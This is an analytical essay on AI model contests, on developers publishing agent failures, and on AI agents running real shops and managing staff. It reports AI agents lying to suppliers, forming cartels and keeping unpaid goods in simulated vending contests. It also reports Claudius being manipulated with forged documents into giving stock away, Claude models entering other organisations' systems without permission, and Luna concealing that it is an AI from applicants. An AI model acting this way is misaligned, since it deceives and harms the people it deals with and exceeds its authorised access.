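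Tests on real work can also check what readers infer from a high score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office. None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. Fable 5.2 may well do 41.3% of a set of freelance projects as well as a professional, but an employer cannot infer that it will do 41.3% of an employee's job.

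## Public contests between rival models

When a developer launches a model, it decides which tests and rivals to show. In a public contest, an organiser gives models from several developers the same task and publishes a ranking. The ranking can help or hurt each developer, while the organiser gets an audience whichever model comes first.

| Contest | Organiser | Entrants and runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
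| Game Arena (chess) | Kaggle and Google DeepMind | Eight models at launch, over 100 matches per pair | o3 and Grok 4 led in August 2025, two Gemini models in February 2026 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Nof1 | Six models, one run each | Qwen3 Max first in November 2025 |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Andon Labs | Three models, four games | GPT-6 Sol won three games in September 2026 |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Andon Labs | Three models, five businesses each | GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least in December 2026 |
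| Pokémon livestreams | Separate individuals | Usually one run at a time | No common ranking |

### Game Arena

In August 2025, Google launched Game Arena, where AI models play strategy games against each other. It runs on Kaggle, a data science website that Google bought in 2017, according to Virtualization Review's *Google's Kaggle Game Arena* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) listed eight entrants for the opening chess tournament: two each from Google and OpenAI, and one each from Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Google therefore both organised the contest and competed in it, as IBM had done with Deep Blue.

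Rival AI models played a knockout chess tournament in which they could not consult a chess program. Each match lasted up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. Esports Radar reported daily broadcasts on YouTube with commentary from Magnus Carlsen and other grandmasters. OpenAI's o3 won, beating Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final.

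A knockout tournament is entertaining to watch but is a poor way to find the best player. Suppose the best model wins 60% of its games against every rival, there are no draws, and each match has four games, plus a fifth if the score is 2–2. The model would win each match about 68% of the time, but it would win the three matches needed to take the tournament only about 32% of the time.

In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google called the knockout tournament an exhibition and said it would instead base the final leaderboard on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Luck can still affect the result over a hundred games, since two equal players could easily finish 58–42. Google also published the code that connects the models to the games.

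Tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025) reported that two models from Google's competitors, o3 and Grok 4, dominated the platform's first chess leaderboard. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in chess and in a new game, Werewolf, where players have to work out who among them is lying. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote that the improvement in chess showed the rapid pace of progress, and described Game Arena as "independent", although it belongs to Google, whose models compete on it. Google planned to end three days of livestreams with a chess match between its own two Gemini models.

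The early defeats are evidence that Google did not design the contest to favour its own models, and the public code would make crude cheating risky. But Google still chooses which games to add and when to publicise the standings, and it could gain a good deal from those choices without interfering in any game.

### Alpha Arena

Nof1, a research firm that studies AI in financial markets, gave six models $10,000 each and had them trade cryptocurrency without human help from 18 October to 3 November 2025. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 explained that it wanted to know whether a language model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance". Its founder, Jay A. Zhang, published the final balances, which ForkLog reported in *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

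| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | Alibaba | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | $4,126 |

Together the models lost $17,702 of the $60,000, a modest price for a contest that news sites covered around the world.

If all six models had been equally good traders, each would have had a one in six chance of finishing first, so a single season is weak evidence of which is best. The press also noticed that the two profitable models were both Chinese, as in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Among six equally good models, the two Chinese ones would take the top two places one time in 15. That is unlikely enough to be interesting, but people spotted the pattern only after seeing the result,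 and they could have spotted others.

The standings also changed a lot over the season. At one point DeepSeek was leading with a 46% gain and GPT-5 was down 75%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. DeepSeek finished with only a 5% gain. Zhang wrote that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end" and congratulated Alibaba's team. DeepSeek might have won if the season had ended earlier. Nof1 had announced the closing time in advance, so it could not pick a moment that suited it.

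All six models traded in the same market over the same 17 days, so a model that tended to bet on rising prices would do well if prices rose, whatever its skill. DataFunTalk's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?* reports large differences between the models in such biases. It also reports that the results were sensitive to the wording of the prompts, so a different prompt might have produced a different winner.

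Other trading tests have only partly reproduced the ranking. In a live currency-trading experiment by the University of Hong Kong, Qwen again made the most money, gaining 9.9%, but DeepSeek lost 15.1%. In late 2025, Nof1 ran another season with US stocks. A "mystery model" won, and Elon Musk then identified it as an experimental version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulated business, brings out behaviour that a solo test can't. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, paid competitors to leave a market and then raised its prices, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*.

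In a summer 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The article lists an average balance of $11,182 for the winner, Claude Opus 5. That is exactly the model's average in the solo test, so someone may have mixed up the two figures.

In September, Andon Labs ran four games between GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The three wins are weak evidence that it is the best model, because if all three were equally good, there would still be a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three games. The solo results are stronger evidence. Over six runs per model, GPT-6 Sol averaged nearly $4,000 more than Grok and over $5,000 more than Opus.

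Second place is a toss-up. Grok beat Opus by about $1,300 in the solo test and lost to it by $164 in the arena.

An agent's arena score also depends on its opponents. A price war lowers every agent's balance, and a cartel can raise it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games, so a rival's score against Opus 5 may reflect Opus 5's offers as much as the rival's ability. Comparing balances from contests with different entrants is therefore unreliable.

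### Pokémon and the trouble with scaffolds

The Pokémon livestreams began as a side project. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, wanted to see how Claude would handle a long task by itself, and had it play the original 1996 game "on a bit of a whim", as The Information put it. His stream inspired Joel Z, a software engineer with no ties to Google, to start one for Gemini.

Viewers compared Claude's and Gemini's attempts at Pokémon. In the spring of 2025, Gemini was further into the game after about 68,000 actions than Claude was after about 215,000. But *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) shows that the models received different information before acting. Both scaffolds supplied a screenshot and some information from the game, but Gemini's added more detailed text labels and a map in text form.

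Neither model was good at reading the game's pictures, so this made a big difference. A model that can't tell a wall from a path will walk into the wall repeatedly. If the software lists the squares it can walk on, the problem disappears, even though the model reads the pictures no better than before. Joel Z was also still changing Gemini's scaffold during the run. On his stream's information page, he responded to viewers who asked whether this was cheating that the project was still in development.

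Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 suggests how much such changes can matter. Gemini took about 813 hours to finish the game on that first run and about half as long on a second run with the completed scaffold. Some of the difference could be luck, since there was only one run of each kind.

OpenAI's models also had a livestream, which used a different scaffold from the others. GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* there in August 2025 in roughly a third as many steps as o3 had needed. Comparing two models on the same stream is fairer than comparing models on different streams, but this result doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done against Claude or Gemini.

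The obvious solution is to give every model the same scaffold. *Research Notes* describes an attempt to do this with Claude, Gemini and o3 on *Pokémon Red*. Even then, someone has to decide how much help is fair. The author added a tool for labelling map locations, had to coach the model firmly to use it, and asked readers whether this was too much "handholding". A tool that makes up for one model's weakness may be useless to another.

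Another approach is to remove nearly all the help, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5's run of *Pokémon FireRed*. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze examined nine existing projects and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. That project had no memory and could not run past 100 turns. In the other eight, a good result could be due to the engineer as much as the model.

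Google disclosed the problem with its comparison when Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on its AI Studio, posted about Gemini's progress and warned that the two agents used different scaffolds. Bradshaw's post shows that this caveat needed a long explanation, and people often leave out such caveats when they repeat a result.

### How many runs would be enough

The number of runs needed to tell two models apart depends on how far apart they are and how much each model's results vary. In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found large variation even between runs of the best models. If the results are roughly normally distributed and both models vary equally, the number of runs for each model is about:

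runs = 16 × (spread ÷ gap)²

Here "gap" is the true difference between the models' averages, and "spread" is the standard deviation of a model's results across runs. This number gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose the spread is $2,000, close to the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs lists for Claude Opus 5. Computing for a solo year with Opus 5.5 costs $476, which gives a rough idea of the bill.

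| True gap | Runs per model | Computing cost for two models |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 16 | $15,000 |
| $1,000 | 64 | $61,000 |
| $500 | 256 | $244,000 |
| $245 | 1,066 | $1 million |

The last row is the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, which ranked second and third on a leaderboard based on five runs of each model. If Andon Labs' margins describe the uncertainty in the average instead of the spread between runs, all these numbers should be about five times as large.

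Five or six runs are enough to find big differences between models, and it isn't worth spending a million dollars to separate second place from third. An organiser could report a tie instead. Giving every model the same simulated weather and suppliers would also reduce the number of runs needed, because luck would affect them all equally.

### The winner that sold nothing

Repeating a contest doesn't help if its ranking measures the wrong thing. In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench, in which three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at $203 and Gemini 4 Neon at $256.

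Andon Labs lists each business's loss, so anyone can check whether the ranking could be due to chance. If we pool the ten results for Astra and Fable and split them at random into two groups of five, a gap at least as large as the observed one appears about one time in four, so Astra's lead could easily be luck. For Astra and Neon, this happens less than one time in 50, so that gap is probably real.

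Astra made no sales, so its lead doesn't show that it is good at business. Faisal reports that it spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery times too strictly. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and $698 of the $826 in revenue, but it spent more than it earned. Fable would have ranked first by revenue, but a model that did nothing would have ranked above all three by profit. Andon Labs wrote that Astra had worked out that "doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

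Bottleneck Labs had a similar problem in its three-day trial. None of its seven models earned any revenue, so sales could not rank them.

### Tuning and disputes over rules

A developer could train its model for a contest, and outsiders would find this hard to detect because the leading developers don't publish their training data. During the chess tournament, Musk wrote that xAI had spent almost no effort on chess. The claim may well be true, but it would also have made a win more impressive and a defeat less embarrassing. Grok 4.20 entered Nof1's stock-trading season before its release, and only xAI could have supplied it. This shows that xAI cared enough to take part, but not that it trained the model to trade.

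Descriptions of a test can also end up in a model's training data by accident. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon Labs reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had recalled the Vending-Bench paper while running the benchmark's simulated vending machine. The model recalled which hidden figures determine each product's sales, but this did not help it much. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th.

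Developers can do little to stay out of these contests, since an organiser can usually enter any model that is sold to the public. They can still object to the rules, as OpenAI did over ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize kept its standard score and published the score from OpenAI's preferred set-up next to it, which let readers judge the objection.

### The case for contests

A developer can't leave a bad result out of somebody else's ranking. OpenAI probably wouldn't have chosen to announce that GPT-5 had lost more than half its money, and OpenAI's o3 won a tournament that Google itself had organised.

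Shared rules also make claims easier to check, particularly when the organiser reads the logs. According to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, Sam Altman of OpenAI mocked Anthropic over an arena result in April 2026, writing that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus had lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The findings of Andon Labs, the arena's organiser, supported his account.

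Five months later, Andon Labs tested newer models from both companies. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up on purpose. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not paid for. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but it rejected price-fixing each of the about thirty times it considered it. Altman's comparison had been fair for the two models he named, but it no longer applied reliably to their successors.

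## Funny failures and a developer's reputation

Rivals, rather than the maker, usually publicise a product's faults, as Sam Altman did when he mocked Claude's lies to suppliers. Anthropic published its office shop's losses itself, then lent the AI agent that ran the shop to a newspaper that was likely to embarrass the company. Some critics see funny failures as a form of advertising. Psychologists have found that admitting a fault can help a person or a company, but only under conditions that an AI agent's blunders may not meet.

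### Three weeks at *The Wall Street Journal*

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic asked *The Wall Street Journal* whether its staff would like to be the first outsiders to try a newer version of Claudius, the agent from the office shop. Joanna Stern, a technology columnist, agreed because it sounded fun. In her article, which To Vima republished, she describes a cabinet with a fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for orders. Andon Labs built and set up the system. It had no locks or sensors, so it relied on customers' honesty and a camera that Stern added. She stocked the machine and logged what arrived.

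The trial began with the older version of Claudius, which was strict while only a few people were in its Slack channel. *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* quotes it refusing to order a PlayStation "under any conditions". Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, invented a company rule and told Claudius that it had to stop charging for goods, so Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", some bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

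By then, Claudius had lost more than $1,000. The *Journal*'s headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the staff returned the PlayStation.

After a week, the newer version took over, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and supervised by the CEO agent, Seymour Cash. Seymour stopped the giveaway, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Long then produced a PDF "proving" that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She added forged notes of a board meeting in which the board suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed it with Claudius and accepted the decision, and everything was free again. The newsroom kept the fish when Andon Labs shut Claudius down after three weeks.

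Stern considered the trial "a complete disaster". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, saw everything that broke as something to fix. He said that earlier models would have done far worse, and that he expected a model like Claudius to make people a lot of money one day. The two views are compatible, because Stern was judging the trial as a shop and Graham as a test, which succeeds if it exposes flaws. But the trial is poor evidence of progress between the two versions, because both ended up giving everything away and the journalists had practised on the first before they tried the second.

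Anthropic and Andon Labs thought Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its record of conversations filled up. Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use. A customer's model might therefore have done better, although it would also build up a long record of conversations in a real shop.

### Was the trial an advertisement?

The *Journal* ran Stern's story on 18 December 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), a blog post that quotes it. Anthropic published its second report on the office shop the same day, so the two probably coordinated their timing. Anthropic referred its readers to the *Journal* for the "creative ways" reporters had found to get free things, but its own report did not state the loss or make clear whether the chart of the project's profits included the *Journal*'s machine.

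The next day, in *Prepare for That Stupid World* (2025), the engineer and novelist Ploum called the story "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic. Ploum thought it looked like critical journalism but left people with the message that AI is funny, not very good yet, and in need of improvement. The statistics blog FlowingData assumed Anthropic had known what would happen. Anthropic had reason to expect trouble, since its own employees had been talking Claudius into bad deals for months.

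Anthropic gave a different reason for inviting the journalists. Its employees were losing interest in tricking Claudius, and it wanted to test the agent among hostile customers in a place it did not control. This explains why it needed outsiders but not why it chose a newspaper, since it could have hired professional testers and kept the results private. Anthropic must have realised that the *Journal* also offered a large audience.

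Even if Anthropic wanted publicity for the trial, that doesn't mean it planned to fail publicly. If it hoped to show off the newer Claudius, the trial went badly, and the coverage was critical. Wilkins called the technology "woefully underdeveloped" and said the idea that it could make anybody a lot of money was a fantasy.

### How a blunder might help

One possible benefit of a funny failure is what psychologists call the pratfall effect. Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966), in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, played male students at the University of Minnesota a recording of someone trying out for a quiz team. In some versions he answered nearly every question correctly, and in others fewer than a third. In half the recordings he also spilled coffee on himself. The spill made the high-scoring candidate more likeable and the low-scoring one less likeable.

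Claudius resembles the mediocre candidate because it was bad at its job before anyone laughed at it. Anthropic may be closer to the brilliant one, at least for readers who already admire its models. The type of blunder could matter too. Jones (1987), in *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, distinguished blunders that are central to the skill being judged from those that are peripheral. Spilling coffee has nothing to do with answering quiz questions, whereas giving away stock is a serious failure at a shopkeeper's main job. Claudius's claim in the office shop that it was wearing a blue blazer was a more harmless mistake.

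Experiments with robots suggest that people can like a machine more without trusting it more. *Understandable Robots* (2022) cites one in which people found a faulty robot more likeable and no less intelligent, but its error was unrelated to its task. In other experiments, people judged faulty robots less competent and less reliable. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on a robot's performance before and after watching a video of it at work. Their estimate of its reliability fell most after a slip or a lapse (roughly, a botched or forgotten step) and hardly changed after one kind of mistaken plan, though the evidence for a difference between the types of failure was weak. Nearly half of those who had seen a slip or a lapse cited the failure as a reason to bet against the robot. A reader could likewise enjoy the story of Claudius and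 still decide not to give an agent access to the company's bank account.

A developer may also benefit from revealing bad news before someone else does, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave 257 students one of three versions of an assault trial. In one, the damaging evidence about the defendant never came up; in another, the prosecutor raised it; and in the third, the defence lawyer raised it first and the prosecutor repeated it. The evidence did less harm when the defence raised it first. The tactic also reduced the harm in a negligence case given to 148 students, where a witness volunteered the damaging fact about himself. It seemed to work by making the side that used it more credible.

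Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that lawyers did not have to play the evidence down, because mock jurors reinterpreted it as less damaging on their own. But the tactic stopped working once the opposing lawyer told the jurors about it. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, similarly found that announcing a crisis before the media did helped a company, except among people who were aware that it was trying to persuade them. People already attached to the brand also reacted more favourably. The research on reputation is mixed, but in *Should the shady steal thunder?*, an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, companies with a good reputation benefited from announcing a crisis first.

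The office shop is an odd case of stealing thunder, because few outsiders would have heard about its losses if Anthropic had kept quiet. The concept fits better if the bad news is that agents in general are unreliable, which customers will discover for themselves. Even then, Lee's result implies that Anthropic would gain nothing from readers who, like Ploum, saw the story as an advertisement.

Jokes may also make people more forgiving when little is at stake. The marketing newsletter Science Says summarises four experiments with 1,919 people, who were up to 47.8% more forgiving of an AI's wrong recommendation if the AI made fun of itself. The benefit disappeared when the failure was serious, such as not paying a refund the customer was owed. *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication*, however, reports two studies in which companies' jokes about their own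 poor service made customers uncomfortable, less forgiving and less willing to return. People in all of these studies were judging a failure in service to a customer, whereas most readers of the *Journal* had lost nothing to Claudius and so may have found it easier to laugh.

A failure can also make a later improvement more impressive. Anthropic began its second report by recalling how badly Claudius had done in the first phase, then wrote that AI capabilities were increasing "at a breathless pace". Without the earlier losses, a small shop's profits would hardly have been newsworthy. But the improved Claudius went broke too in the *Journal* trial, which weakened this account of progress, and Anthropic still pointed its readers to the article.

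### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI developer gains by publicising its agent's failures. The closest research is on how companies should respond once a failure is known. For example, *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) examines denials, excuses and apologies.

De Freitas (2025) writes in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that after one AI system fails, people lose trust in others. They also judge an AI more harshly if its makers have given it human traits, which is a risk for an agent with a name and a job title. People blame a company more for a failure if it has overstated what its AI can do, so admitting an agent's limits early could protect the company later.

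A researcher could test this by giving some people Stern's article, others an equally lively account of a successful AI shop, and a third group nothing. All three groups would say how much they liked Anthropic, how fast they expected agents to improve, and whether they would let Claude order supplies for their own office. If Stern's readers liked Anthropic more but trusted Claude less with an order, the story would have helped the company's image but reduced trust in its product. Telling half of Stern's readers that Anthropic had proposed the trial would show whether Lee's finding applies here.

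### Criti-hype

Claudius made AI look weak, but critics also accuse developers of promoting themselves with results that make AI look frighteningly strong. This is usually called "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He meant mainly academics and other outsiders who believe a company's boasts and turn them into warnings. The meaning has since shifted, and *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for a campaign against AI, defines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

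The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Richard Seymour did not doubt Coxon's good faith, but argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such warnings present the industry's work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, agreed that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Company reports attract the same suspicion. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) praises an article by the computer scientist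 Cal Newport about *When A.I. Builds Itself*, an Anthropic report on the prospect of AI designing its own successor.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He also points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had an AI company. Several people have also given up valuable shares to leave a developer and warn the public.

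This is a strong answer to the claim that executives invented the danger to sell software. It does not refute Seymour or Serazio, because they accept that the warnings may be sincere and argue only about their effect. But neither writer shows that the warnings have brought in customers or investors.

They may even have driven some away. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, compares AI companies with airlines, which by the 1930s kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements so that nobody would think of a crash. She notes that nearly half of American adults under 30 now believe AI does more harm than good. Amodei blames this distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough benefits, and the polls can't show who is right. The effect may also depend on the audience. Gioino reports that Anthropic's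 emphasis on safety has reassured business customers, who matter more to its sales than the average poll respondent.

If a weak agent is good advertising because it is charming, and a strong one because it is frightening, then any result a developer publishes would fit the theory that it publishes these experiments as advertising. To make the theory testable, critics would have to say which failures a company with this strategy would not publish.

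### Simpler explanations for the comedy

Anthropic's employees probably found Claudius funny without prompting from the marketing department. They tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price and got it to end every message with a particular emoji. The jokes in Anthropic's second report are also partly for insiders. One heading, "RAG to riches?", is a pun on retrieval-augmented generation, a way of letting a model look things up that most newspaper readers have never heard of.

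Journalists supplied much of the rest of the humor. At the *Journal*, they invented the Soviet vending machine and forged the board's decision. The newspaper promotes the series that includes Stern's video, *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*, as "creative and humorous videos". Al-Sibai had called even the first phase "nothing short of hilarious" in *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*. The Decoder included the agents' "eternal transcendence" in its headline about the second phase.

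So Anthropic could have written a balanced report and still become known for the silly parts. But it chose whom to invite, and it could hardly have expected a dry technical article from a columnist known for humorous videos.

### Failures that are not funny

Anthropic has published serious failures as well as charming ones, so charm can't be its only reason for publishing them. In October 2026, it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, a sober account of how one of its models had affected real people and organisations during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had already reported the incident. A month earlier, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic had found these cases itself and said it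 had notified everyone affected.

These disclosures are better evidence of candour than the fish story, because they could expose Anthropic to lawsuits or new regulation. They aren't proof, since Anthropic found the fourth case after gathering records to share with METR and may have expected outsiders to learn about it anyway. A determined critic could also call the reports criti-hype, because a model that can break into a computer system is clearly capable. But if Anthropic only wanted to advertise that skill, it could have used a harmless demonstration.

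Developers generally say less about their models' risks than about their abilities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers 13 companies, gives them only 32% for disclosing risks. Its explanation is that good test results help sell a model, while reporting risks can lead to lawsuits. Companies outside the AI industry also say little about risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most acknowledge no AI risks in public, and that acknowledging them earns little credit and may attract criticism. More companies would probably admit problems if doing so reliably won trust.

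Developers may find dull failures the hardest to publish. If an agent underpriced a customer's stock for six months, the story would be neither charming nor frightening, and publishing it would probably reduce the developer's sales. The developer might also need the customer's permission. The closest example Anthropic has published is Claude Fable 5's mediocre vending score.

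## The charge that experiments make autonomous agents seem normal

A story about an AI shopkeeper that gives away a live fish may lower readers' opinion of the shopkeeper, but it also gets them used to the idea of an AI keeping a shop. Some people find that more troubling than anything the story does for a developer's reputation. Set out in full, the charge is:

1. Companies and charities put AI agents in charge of real money and real people.
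2. As people hear about more of these agents, they start to see them as ordinary.
3. They therefore accept agents before anyone has properly debated them or set up safeguards.
4. The organisers of the experiments profit from this acceptance.

Critics rarely argue in full that the experiments make autonomous agents seem normal. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects to agents wasting strangers' time. The painter of Andon Market's mural objected to doing publicity for the company behind the shop. Both objections would matter even if the experiments had no effect on public opinion.

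### Working for Luna

Andon Market clearly fits the first part of the charge. Luna, the agent that manages the shop, wrote the job advert, set the pay and chose whom to hire. According to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, more than 100 people applied. Luna immediately rejected many of them, including students looking for part-time work, and interviewed about 20. At first, the only benefit it offered was a discount on the shop's goods.

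Luna interviewed applicants on Google Meet with its camera off, although Andon Labs's launch post, quoted by blooloop, called these phone interviews. Luna told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, and one could not understand why the interviewer would not show its face. When someone at Andon Labs asked about the policy, Luna replied that mentioning AI in the advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Andon Labs has since been open with journalists about this, but that doesn't help applicants who prepared for an interview without being told something that might have deterred them.

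Luna also monitors the staff through security camera stills. It once detected an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and tightened the staff handbook's phone rules in response. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, told NBC News that this felt "dystopian".

The people who worked for Luna had different opinions of it. The store lead told NBC News that knowing an AI was watching was "not that bad, at least not yet". He found the job on a website where he was used to seeing AI scams, and said the interview left him impressed but "a little jarred". In August, another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", partly because his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop was losing money.

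The painter had a much worse time. Luna had found several muralists online and emailed them a design of a smiling moon, and the one it chose did not know at first that the client was an AI. The painter called the experience "a bit demoralizing and depressing" and said it had felt like a scam until they confronted the agent. They finished the mural but asked NBC News not to publish their name because they feared that Luna might retaliate.

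The difference probably has a lot to do with what each person knew and could rely on. The two employees knew who their manager was, and Andon Labs guaranteed their pay. The painter was a contractor who found out partway through the job. Three people are also a tiny sample, and anyone who strongly disliked the idea of an AI boss would have been less likely to take the job or stay in it.

Pay may also have been a problem. Barmann links to an earlier SFist story whose headline accused Luna of paying female employees less. With so few staff, one difference in pay can't show that Luna discriminates, although it could still be unfair to the person paid less.

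### The dismissal

Under Luna's staff handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. But according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and Luna kept forgiving the lateness.

Luna had responded to the problem with warnings and extra training over several months, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna also approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. On another occasion, Barmann reports, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody would be in charge of the shop if the employee left.

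Andon Labs eventually stepped in and told Luna to search its memory for the rules and then "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning and then a dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee themselves, because Luna had advised that a human should have the conversation.

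Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time, but this overstates the AI's role. The company raised the issue, put the question to the AI, checked its answer and dismissed the worker, who was legally the company's own employee. The question was also leading, because most managers would infer that a shop's owner wanted somebody gone if the owner asked whether that person was "really the right fit".

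Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same conclusion, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the same question, they may only show that the best models are good at taking hints. A fairer test would be to give each model the handbook and the attendance record and see whether it acted without being asked. It is also unclear which model made the recommendation, since Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna between April and August.

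The company did admit in its post that this was a single event and that it had needed to remind Luna to act. Later coverage has dropped these caveats. The summary of KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode from December 2026, states simply that in August "an AI fired a human for the first time" and that Luna made the decision. People who know the story only from such summaries will think that agents already dismiss staff by themselves. Journalists created this false impression by shortening the story, but Andon Labs had chosen to lead with the claim they shortened.

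The dismissal does not look harsh. Petersson said a human manager would have acted much sooner, and the colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires agreed that the worker had been unreliable. The inconsistent enforcement is a better reason for complaint. A worker whose manager forgives lateness for months may reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter, and then lose the job under a rule the manager had forgotten. None of these reports includes the dismissed worker's account.

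### The café and the inspectors

An agent named Mona manages Andon Labs' Stockholm café, which drew the attention of Sweden's labour authorities and passed an inspection. Petersson told this story to executives at the *Fortune* conference in June 2026, and Lichtenberg reported it as one of the most striking moments of the company's year. Lichtenberg cites no document from the authorities, so it is unclear what the inspectors examined or whether they asked for changes.

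Passing the inspection is a good sign for the café's staff. But labour inspectors check whether a workplace follows existing rules, and most of those rules were written for human managers. A café could have safe equipment, legal hours and proper contracts and still have an AI manager that forgets its own handbook. Petersson used the result to show executives how far agents had come, but an inspection of one café can't establish that.

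Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. The baristas held Mona to account by displaying the strangest purchases where customers could see them, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". This suggests they felt freer to mock their manager than many people with human managers do.

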